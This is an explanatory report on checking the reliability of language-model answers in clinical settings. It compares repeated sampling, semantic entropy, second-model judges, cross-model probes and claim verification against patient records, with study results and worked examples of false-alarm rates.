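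Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting makes a model less accurate on a question. Two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions, each at least 64 times. A vote over 64 runs was less likely to be right than a single run on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on a minority of questions. Many of the losses must also have been small. If a model is right on one run in ten, voting lowers its accuracy on that question from 10% to nearly zero, which counts as damage even though a single run was already wrong 90% of the time.

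High agreement was a poor guide to accuracy for these models. On the questions where the runs agreed most, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Stronger models on easier questions should do much better, but a hospital can't assume that four matching answers out of five mean an 80% chance of being right.

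### Semantic entropy

Counting how often the most common answer appears ignores how scattered the other answers are. Semantic entropy, the −Σ p log p measure introduced earlier, takes this into account. The best-known form of the method comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who developed a measure that three of the four had introduced in 2023.

Suppose a model answers a dosing question ten times, giving 1,000 mg in five runs, 750 mg in three and 250 mg in two. Using natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is:

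−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

If all ten runs give 1,000 mg, the entropy is zero. If they give ten different doses, the entropy is 2.30, the maximum for ten runs. A model that gave 1,000 mg five times and five other doses once each would have an entropy of 1.50. The entropy would be lower if those other five answers were less scattered, even though the most common answer would still have a 50% share.

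This version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each answer using token probabilities when they are available, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform similarly.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" describes a method for detecting confabulations, its term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one set from the life sciences, its average AUROC was 0.790. The best alternative, which asked the model whether its own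 answer was true, scored 0.698. The models were small or medium-sized ones from 2023, such as Llama 2.

Retries also worked fairly well on medical questions in Savage's study, which used open-ended questions from licensing exams, published case reports and a set written by doctors at Stanford. With GPT-4, the best measure of agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment. Agreement usually did better than token probability or stated confidence, although stated confidence was best for Llama 3's diagnoses and token probability for Llama 2's treatments. Most measures were worse at identifying wrong treatments than wrong diagnoses. Savage and colleagues suggest this could be because several treatments are often partly right. A model might then switch between two reasonable drugs, which would look like uncertainty, or choose the second-best one every time.

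To check longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and tested each one separately. For each claim, software wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy then picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The same approach could work for a discharge summary if the model had the patient's record each time it answered. Checking 40 claims with two questions each would take 240 extra answers, and it would still miss omissions.

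### Errors that every run repeats

If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p on each run, all n runs will give it with probability pⁿ. The table shows how often a wrong answer would get through a check that flags any disagreement.

| Chance of the wrong answer on each run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
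| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 86% |

Extra runs help when the model's answers vary. If each run has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, five runs miss only 8% of the errors, and 15 runs miss almost none. If the chance is 99%, five runs miss 95% of the errors, and 15 runs still miss 86%.

If a model gives a particular answer on only 55% of runs, five runs will still all produce that answer about 5% of the time. Fifteen runs will all produce it about as often if the model gives it on 82% of runs. More runs therefore give a hospital a better estimate of how often the model gives an answer, but not of whether the answer is right.

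Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that repeated asking misses. They compared a model's answer at temperature 0 with 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if any differed in meaning. The questions came from one science set and one trivia set.

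They then tested several ways of detecting errors on right answers mixed with either inconsistent or self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.882 with inconsistent errors to 0.461 with self-consistent ones. Much of this fall follows from the definition of a self-consistent error, because an answer repeated in 15 runs will almost always have an entropy near zero, while some right answers vary a little. A score below 0.5 means that the errors tended to look more certain than the right answers.

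The results for other measures are more informative, because the definition doesn't force them to fail. On the same questions, AUROC fell from 0.819 to 0.633 for token probability, from 0.763 to 0.625 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and from 0.925 to 0.792 for a classifier that read the model's internal activations. The classifier did best, but a hospital can only use one with a model whose internals it can access. A self-consistent error is therefore also likely to be a high-confidence error by other measures.

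Using a larger model doesn't seem to remove these errors. Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Suppose a small model makes 200 errors and a larger one makes 80, and 40 of each model's errors are self-consistent. Retries could catch at most 80% of the small model's errors and half of the larger model's.

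Tan and colleagues did not establish why these errors persist. They suggest that common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training may be responsible. Some errors could also arise when a larger model repeats one wrong answer where a smaller model gave several different ones. Different models often make different self-consistent errors, so they built a detector that uses a second model.

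### What reasoning does to repeated errors

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The effect of this on repeated errors is hard to measure by comparing different models, because the models also differ in size and training data. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem by testing two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6.

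The study measures how alike a model's wrong answers are with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random from the same problem are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times the model gave wrong answer a. Suppose five of eight runs are wrong, with three giving 1,000 mg, one giving 750 mg and one giving 250 mg. The index is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. If all five wrong runs gave 1,000 mg, it would be 1. The collision index leaves out the three right answers, whereas semantic entropy would use all eight.

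The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Questions | 8B model, reasoning off | 8B model, reasoning on | 32B model, reasoning off | 32B model, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
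| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

If reasoning made no difference, all ten results would go in the same direction about once in 1,000 times. The ten comparisons aren't fully independent, though, since they come from only two models. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the main evidence is their consistent direction.

The index might be higher with reasoning on only because reasoning solves the easier problems and leaves harder ones, which might attract the same wrong answer in either mode. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems where the model gave at least two wrong answers in each mode. One comparison had too few problems left, but the index was still higher with reasoning on in the other nine, and the typical difference hardly changed.

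Reasoning also made errors much rarer. On average, the models were right on fewer than half their runs for 36.9% of the problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. Reasoning may remove slips that differ from run to run, such as arithmetic mistakes, but be less likely to correct a misreading of the question that leads to the same wrong answer every time. This is a plausible explanation for both results, but Althoubi didn't test it. In a hospital, switching reasoning on would probably reduce the total number of repeated errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors would get past a retry check.

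The two effects roughly cancelled out when Althoubi measured the benefit of voting. On MATH-500, going from one run to a vote over eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for models that didn't. Accuracy rose less for the reasoning models (1.1 points, compared with 3.5) because they had fewer errors left to correct.

Althoubi also tested whether a vote works better when answers with higher confidence count for more. Testing seven ways of weighting the votes on eight models and five sets of questions gave 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right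 56.3% of the time.

Bahuguna's results suggest that weighting votes by token probability adds so little because nearly every vote gets almost the same weight. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned before choosing an option, and even in runs that disagreed with the majority, the letter it chose was typically hundreds of millions of times more likely than the next most likely letter. The reasoning had already settled the answer by the time the model wrote the letter, so a wrong letter could be as probable as a right one.

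Retries could still be one of the better ways to rank answers by risk, even though they fail on the errors that every run repeats. In Althoubi's Qwen3 tests, the AUROC of agreement across all errors, not just self-consistent ones, was 0.918 to 0.956 on MATH-500 and 0.805 to 0.893 on the other four sets combined. In each comparison, it was slightly lower with reasoning on. However, the problems were mostly mathematics and science, and the models were open, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for clinical questions or the largest models.

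### A clinical test that counts harm

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement exposes the errors most likely to harm a patient. The test, RadSaFE-200, has 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. A radiologist labelled an option as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The radiologist also labelled a smaller group of options as unsafe, because they directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation, and marked options that contradicted the evidence for the question. A second radiologist labelled all the options without seeing the first set of labels.

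The researchers asked 34 open models every question repeatedly and measured confidence by how consistent each model's answers were. The score is 1 if every run picks the same option and falls as the answers spread out. It is calculated from entropy, so it differs from the percentage of runs that agree. The researchers called an answer dangerously overconfident if it was a high-risk or unsafe error with a score of at least 0.80. If they used the usual formula, which divides the entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from one, reaching 0.80 would require at least 19 of 20 runs to agree.

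When the models received only the question and its options, confidence averaged 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues conclude that confidence isn't a reliable safety signal. The averages don't quite establish that, because a seven-point gap could still help rank answers, but the number of high-risk errors above the confidence threshold is stronger evidence. Each model answered the questions under six conditions. The last column of the table gives the share of high-risk errors made with high confidence, calculated by dividing dangerous overconfidence by the high-risk error rate.

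| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk errors with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 67% |
| Evidence written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 62% |
| The same evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 66% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 59% |
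| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 78% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 57% |

A check that released every answer scoring 0.80 or more would have let through more than half of the high-risk errors in every condition.

Evidence written by clinicians cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, but the remaining errors were no easier to spot, because their average confidence was still 85.4%. No hospital could expect results this good, because the clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote the evidence. Adding one distracting sentence reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised dangerous overconfidence by almost half, from 1.6% to 2.3%.

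Compared with a single search, the multi-step search raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but dangerous overconfidence also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%. Wind and colleagues prepared one report for each question and gave it to every model. A misleading report could therefore push all of a model's runs towards the same wrong option, much as a false line in a patient's chart would. The runs might disagree more often if a hospital's software repeated the search each time it asked the question again, but the researchers didn't test this.

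Taking a majority vote over repeated answers from the same model changed average results by less than one percentage point. The researchers compared this vote with a single answer for eight of the models, using 20 runs for most but only five for DeepSeek-V3.2 and three for DeepSeek-R1. With no outside evidence, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. High-risk errors fell from 7.4% to 6.9% with passages from a single search, and stayed at 2.8% with the clinician's evidence and a distracting sentence.

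Flagging disagreement would have helped more than voting, but not enough. After voting without outside evidence, 9.1% of all answers were high-risk errors, including 6.9% that were dangerously overconfident, so about three-quarters of the high-risk errors would have passed a check with a threshold of 0.80. Wind and colleagues also tested votes among three different models, which sometimes all chose the same wrong option.

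These results come from multiple-choice questions with only four or five possible answers, so repeated runs are more likely to agree than they would be on open-ended questions. The questions also describe images in words, so they don't test how consistently a model reads a scan.

### Consistent models and medical mistakes

Software can also ask a model to review its answer instead of producing a new one. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied how often the reviews of ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with the models' own earlier output. In one test, a model wrote an example of a concept and then judged whether the example was valid. In another, it wrote an answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation and then judged whether the explanation was complete. Mancoridis and Hitzig call the rate of agreement self-consistency, but it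 does not measure whether repeated runs match.

The researchers compared these rates with how often each model reproduced known medical mistakes, using written cases in which physicians had confirmed that a model's answer was wrong. The more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. Consistency was scored on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers estimated that a model scoring 0.2 higher than another with the same exam accuracy would have about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

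This relationship between models (p = 0.036) is based on only ten models, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. It also didn't hold within a single model, where the medical concepts applied most consistently weren't the ones with the most mistakes (p = 0.66). A hospital could take the result as a reason not to choose a model based on its consistency, but couldn't use it to decide which of a model's answers to check.

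The test with incomplete explanations accounted for much of the relationship. Those explanations resemble the triage advice in which the physicians had found mistakes. That advice was broadly sensible but left out warning signs or when to seek urgent care. A model that accepts its own incomplete explanations may also accept advice with a missing warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a general tendency to answer yes. Either way, a model's approval of its own advice is weak evidence that the advice is complete.

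### When a retry is worth its cost

Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and grouping free-text answers by meaning adds to that. The method Farquhar and colleagues used takes 18 short comparisons to sort ten answers if they all mean the same thing, and up to 90 if they all differ. Ordinary software can compare doses and multiple-choice answers without this grouping step.

Retries needn't take much longer if they run at the same time. In Wind's study, without outside evidence, a single answer took an average of 42.0 seconds per question and voting took 46.8 seconds. Savage and colleagues still consider retries a poor choice for urgent or very frequent tasks.

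A hospital can reduce the number of runs by stopping early. If it flags any disagreement, the software can stop at the first answer that differs, because further runs won't change the outcome. For voting, Bahuguna tested a rule that started with eight runs and went on to 64 only if fewer than six agreed. The rule used 29% to 37% fewer runs on average than always using 64, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points.

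Whether the cost is justified depends mostly on how many of the model's errors vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers 1,000 dosing questions and gets 100 wrong. In 60 of these, it gives the wrong dose on 60% of its runs, and in the other 40 it gives the wrong dose on 99%. Five runs would catch about 55 of the first group but only about two of the second. This would reduce the undetected errors from 100 to about 43, which is useful for a few thousand cheap runs. However, each remaining error would reach the clinician after five matching answers. If the software displayed that agreement, the clinician could find the errors harder to doubt.

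Retries are therefore useful for short answers with many possible values, such as doses, dates and names of rare drugs, especially from a smaller model that often guesses. They are less useful for a yes-or-no question, where guesses match by chance, or for a question about a document that contains the error. A hospital can test whether retries would help by running past cases with known answers five times each and counting how many errors repeat.

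### Changing the question between runs

Repeating the same input tests only whether the answer depends on the random choice of tokens. The answer can also depend on medically irrelevant features of the input, such as the order of the options. A model biased towards option B would choose it on all 20 runs, and the check would record perfect agreement. If the software shuffled the options before each run and compared the doses instead of the letters, the same bias would produce several different doses.

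In a 2026 study by Ding, summarised by Althoubi, some of the agreement between repeated answers seems to have depended on where the options appeared rather than on what they meant. Shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the data came from runs that students submitted separately, without a record of the exact model versions.

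For open-ended questions, software can reword the question, list the facts in a different order or write a dose in different units. It can also reverse the question. After asking for a dose, it might ask in a fresh session whether 1,000 mg a day is safe for a patient with the same kidney function. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing as an extension of semantic entropy, though they didn't test it.

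Results from Simhi and colleagues suggest that asking the same model again could catch confident errors. Models that gave a confident wrong answer when the prompt included a schoolchild's plea for help had reliably answered the plain question correctly.

Running five different wordings once each at a temperature above 0 costs about the same as five identical runs, and the answers still include the random variation that identical runs would show. It also raises more false alarms, because a rewording can accidentally change what the question means, and the model may change a right answer just because the wording changed. The hospital should have a clinician approve the wordings, or the rules for producing them, and then measure how many right answers the check would flag on past cases.

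Rewording the question can't expose every error. If the model learned an outdated dose or the chart contains a false statement, the model may give the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

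## Checking the answer with a second model or against the record

A second checker can catch an error that a model repeats however the question is worded, because it judges the answer using something the first model lacked. This could be another model's training, a fixed rule or a source document such as the patient's record.

A second model's usefulness as a checker depends heavily on whether it makes the same errors as the first, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 dosing questions wrong, and a hospital compares its answers with those of another model that is also 98% accurate. If their errors are unrelated, both models will be wrong on fewer than one question on average, so the comparison will expose nearly all 20 errors. But if they give the same wrong dose on 12 questions, it will expose only eight.

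### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards. One, Stanford's HELM, had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions. On HELM, which has four options per question, when both models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

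Buying the second model from a different company helps less than one might expect. When both models were wrong, two from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than other pairs, by about two percentage points on HELM and about seven on the larger leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect than company on HELM, where the estimated agreement rises from 60% to 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, it rises by only five points. A hospital would want two accurate models, which make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

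A few shared errors come from mistakes in the exam. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found seven questions where at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of these, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are too rare to explain much of the overlap in models' errors, but a hospital should check its answer key if several models agree on a different answer.

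### A second model that answers blind

In the simplest check, software sends the original question to a second model in a fresh session, without the first model's answer, because a model that sees that answer may simply accept it. The software converts both answers to the same form, such as milligrams per day for doses, and compares them. If they differ, a person reviews the case. This check requires one extra answer, while asking the first model the same question five times requires four.

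*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a study of models used in software development, describes agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and defaults. It describes disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking. The researchers found their first silently wrong code translation only because they tried a second model to save money and its output differed. A disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong, or that either is, since two different antibiotics can both be reasonable.

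With three models, software can take a majority vote instead. Wind and colleagues tested four fixed teams of three on RadSaFE-200, their set of radiology questions. The table gives the share of questions on which the vote was wrong and the share on which all three models chose the same wrong option. The percentages in brackets, calculated from the reported figures, show what share of the vote's errors were unanimous. The last team's unanimous error rate is calculated from the reported averages.

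| Team | Vote wrong, question only | All three wrong together | Vote wrong, with search passages | All three wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized models from three companies | 13.5% | 4.5% (33%) | 14.0% | 5.5% (39%) |
| Large models from three companies | 14.5% | 7.0% (48%) | 13.0% | 9.0% (69%) |
| Three sizes of Qwen3 | 20.0% | 7.5% (38%) | 17.5% | 5.5% (31%) |
| Small, mid-sized and large models from three companies | 20.0% | 4.5% (23%) | 13.5% | 6.0% (44%) |
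| Average | 17.0% | 5.9% (35%) | 14.5% | 6.5% (45%) |

On average, the vote was slightly less accurate than the best of the three models and made slightly more high-risk errors. A hospital that already knew which model was best would have gained nothing by adding the other two.

Flagging disagreement would have done more. Without outside evidence, a rule that released only unanimous answers would have stopped about two-thirds of the vote's errors. A person would also have had to check every question that the vote got right but one of the three models got wrong.

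The team of large models had the highest share of unanimous errors, which fits the finding that accurate models have more errors in common. That share rose to 69% when all three models received the same passages from a search. A misleading passage may have affected them all, but the study didn't isolate this effect.

### A second model that judges the first answer

Comparing two answers works for a dose, but two discharge summaries will differ in many harmless ways. For longer text, software can give the second model the question, the first model's answer and any source material, and ask whether the answer is right. The second model, called the judge, returns a verdict and a reason, and can identify the sentence it marked as wrong.

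A model that judges another model's answers tends to accept errors it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared wrong answers as right. It also underrated more accurate models. A hospital that uses a small, cheap model to judge a stronger one should therefore expect it to reject many right answers.

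The judge doesn't have to write a verdict at all. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes running the first model's answer through a second model and measuring how improbable that model finds it. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p_i)

Here n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the second model gives to token i. In the earlier example, the first model's probabilities for "1,000 mg once daily" give a perplexity of 1.2. If a second model gave "1,000" a probability of 0.02 and gave the other tokens the same probabilities as the first model, its perplexity would be 2.7. The method is meant to catch cases where the first model is wrong but certain. It needs only one quick pass through the second model, which doesn't have to generate any text. Like other averages over tokens, perplexity can hide one bad number in a long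 sentence. The method also requires the second model's vendor to return probabilities for text the model didn't write.

Tan and colleagues used a second model's internal activations in their detector for self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Their method, the cross-model probe, starts by feeding the question and the first model's answer into the second model and recording its activations. A small classifier, trained on answers that someone has already graded, turns those activations into an error score. Another classifier does the same with the first model's activations. The final score is a weighted average:

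score = (1 − λ) × first model's error score + λ × second model's error score

The researchers chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that worked best on a separate set of graded answers.

For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the probe raised the AUROC for separating self-consistent errors from right answers from 0.792 to 0.866. Across four models and two sets of questions, the gain was between 0.015 and 0.082. When the researchers trained the classifiers on one set of questions and tested them on the other, the starting scores were mostly lower but the gain was larger, between 0.050 and 0.100. This test is closer to what a hospital would face, because the hospital's new questions will differ from the ones it has graded.

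Much of the benefit may come from the size of the second model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the AUROC was 0.825 without a second model. These are the scores with four different ones:

| Second model | Family | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Different | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Different | 0.879 |

Changing the model family added about 0.01, and moving from a small model to a large one added more than 0.03. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight for the first model's own score was zero. A hospital that can afford to run a much larger model as a checker might do better to have that model answer the question instead. The probe also requires graded answers and two models whose activations the hospital can read, which rules out most commercial products.

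### Reconciling the probe with the votes

The 9.6% overlap makes a second model look like an excellent check, but the votes suggest that strong models often fail together. These findings conflict partly because they divide by different totals. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on ten of the questions, and on six of those they give the same wrong answer. Researchers could report those six shared errors in at least four ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses one of them, dividing by all cases except those that both models get right.

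| Shared errors as a share of | Calculation | Result | Closest study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 6 / 100 | 6% | Wind and colleagues |
| Questions at least one model got wrong | 6 / 30 | 20% | *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* |
| One model's errors | 6 / 20 | 30% | Tan and colleagues |
| Questions both models got wrong | 6 / 10 | 60% | Kim, Garg and colleagues |

For a hospital, the most useful figure is the share of the first model's errors that the check will miss. The radiology teams' 5.9% of all questions is 35% of the vote's errors, but even that isn't quite comparable with the 9.6%. A majority vote is usually wrong only when at least two of the three models are, so the vote's errors leave out most of the questions that only one model got wrong, which are the errors a comparison catches most easily.

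The multiple-choice format explains some of the remaining difference. Two wrong guesses match a third of the time when there are only three wrong options, but rarely on an open question about a date or a dose. The test with the 9.6% overlap was also stricter, since the second model had to repeat the error consistently, not just once. Llama-3.1-70B is also five times the size of Qwen2.5-14B, so it probably got many of the questions right.

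A second model should therefore be most useful for open questions with many possible answers, and least useful for a choice between two drugs. But neither study tested open clinical questions. A hospital can measure the overlap by running both models on past cases and counting how many of the first model's self-consistent errors the second one repeats.

### Comparing each claim with the record

A check can also be independent of the model by using different evidence. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares a hospital summary with the patient's record one claim at a time. The system uses Llama-3.1-70B throughout, and the same model wrote the summaries in the test, so the check's independence comes from the record.

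The system first splits the summary into short claims that each state one thing, such as "the patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". It splits every note in the record the same way and stores the results in a searchable database. For each claim in the summary, it retrieves the most relevant entries, along with their note type, author type and time. The model then compares the claim with those entries and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed.

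In one example, a summary stated that doctors had put a man with an infected bile duct on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock. The system labelled this claim "not supported" because the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason. It labelled another claim, that he had arrived with vomiting, "not addressed". Both claims would look plausible to a doctor reading about a patient with that infection.

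Chung and colleagues tested the system on 13,290 statements from summaries about 100 patients. Three clinicians rated each statement, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per rating. At that speed, a person would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 statements.

The system's labels matched the clinicians' final verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that the system is better than the average clinician at this task, but the two figures measure different things. The final verdict came from a majority vote, with further review where needed, and a clinician will match the majority more often than they match another individual. If every disagreement was two against one, clinicians who agreed with each other 88.5% of the time would have matched the majority about 94% of the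 time. (That figure flatters them a little, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the majority.)

Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a checker finds errors, because most claims in a summary are supported. If 90% are, a checker that approved everything would be right 90% of the time. The clinicians often disagreed about which claims were not supported. Among claims in model-written summaries that at least one clinician labeled "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. That is about the rate one would expect if only one of the three clinicians objected to most of these claims, since one of the three pairs would then agree. A hospital's own reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error.

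The judge's instructions have to settle such cases in advance. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) gives a prompt for comparing claims with the treating clinician's summary. A claim counts as contradicted if it gives a different value, drug or degree of certainty, so "the patient has pneumonia" fails if the clinician wrote "possible pneumonia". The prompt also forbids the judge from using outside medical knowledge. The judge must therefore mark a claim that the summary doesn't mention as "not addressed", which prevents it from approving an invented claim because it sounds right.

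A statement marked "Not addressed" may still be true. The doctors who wrote the original summaries in the VeriFact test had talked to patients and read notes from other departments, which the database didn't contain. Similarly, an AI scribe's note will contain things the patient said for the first time that day, so software should compare the note with the recording or transcript as well as the patient's record.

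To find omissions, software has to run the comparison in reverse. It starts from a list of things that must appear, such as allergies, current drugs and abnormal test results, and looks for each one in the summary. The list can't cover everything, but this check would catch a missing allergy.

For a drug dose, a fixed rule may be better than a second model. Software extracts the drug, dose and frequency from the answer, calculates the daily total, and looks up the maximum for the patient's kidney function in a drug database. If the maximum is 500 mg a day, the rule will block a daily dose of 1,000 mg however confident the model is. The check can fail if the software misreads the answer or the database is out of date, but those failures are largely unrelated to the model's own errors. The rule would still pass a safe dose of the wrong drug. To catch that, software can retrieve the relevant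 guideline and use a judge model to check whether the recommendation follows it. This check will produce more false alarms than the dose rule, because doctors often have good reasons to depart from a guideline.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 2% are wrong. A checker flags 80% of the wrong outputs (its sensitivity, also called recall) and passes 95% of the right ones (its specificity).

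| Output | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Right | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The checker catches 16 of the 20 errors but raises 65 alarms, so only about one alarm in four is real. This share is the checker's precision:

precision = (sensitivity × error rate) / (sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate))

Raising sensitivity to 95% would catch three more errors but increase precision only from 25% to 28%. Raising specificity to 99% would cut false alarms from 49 to about ten and increase precision to 62%. Reviewers who find that most alarms are false may start to dismiss them all, so a checker with too many false alarms can catch few errors in practice.

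The second model's sensitivity may also be below its 80% average for self-consistent errors, which matter most here. If it shares those errors with the first model, the 16 errors it catches may be mostly ones that a retry would have caught anyway. A hospital should measure sensitivity separately for the errors that its other checks miss.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tried to reduce false alarms on real radiology reports. They took 1,000 reports that no physician had flagged as erroneous and had OpenAI's o3 look for mistakes, such as a finding described as on the left in one sentence and on the right in another. In the first of three designs, o3 read the whole report and did everything in one prompt. The second design first used a much cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, to remove headers and other clutter.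 The third also split o3's work into two steps, listing possible errors and then re-examining each one.

| Design | Reports flagged | Real errors | Precision | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 191 | 12 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Clean-up first | 164 | 13 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| Clean-up, detection, then verification | 88 | 14 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

Splitting the work more than halved the number of alarms without losing any real errors. If a radiologist spends a minute on each flagged report, at the study's rate of $4.74 a minute, the total cost per real error falls from about $76 to $30. The saving may be smaller in practice because the remaining alarms were harder to judge. Of 30 sampled false alarms from the third design, 16 were triggered by clinically equivalent wording and 13 by a supposed contradiction that the report didn't support.

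It isn't clear how much the final step contributed, because the paper gives 88 as both the number of candidate errors sent for verification and the number of reports flagged at the end. Precision fell to 8.1% when the researchers replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini.

Nobody knows the recall of these designs because the reviewers read only the flagged reports. The 14 errors they found could be nearly all of the errors or a small fraction. The precision figures are probably too low, since the reviewers couldn't look at the scans and counted any flag they couldn't confirm as a false alarm. The reports were also written by people rather than models. The check could find only errors that made a report inconsistent with itself, so it would pass a report from a fluent model that misread the scan in the same way throughout.

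Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) also measured recall in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, using 925 clinical notes. Of these, 475 contained one plausible error planted by clinically trained annotators, such as a diagnosis of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy changed to aortic stenosis. For each new note, the software retrieved the ten most similar notes from a separate training set, some with errors and some without, and added them to the prompt as examples.

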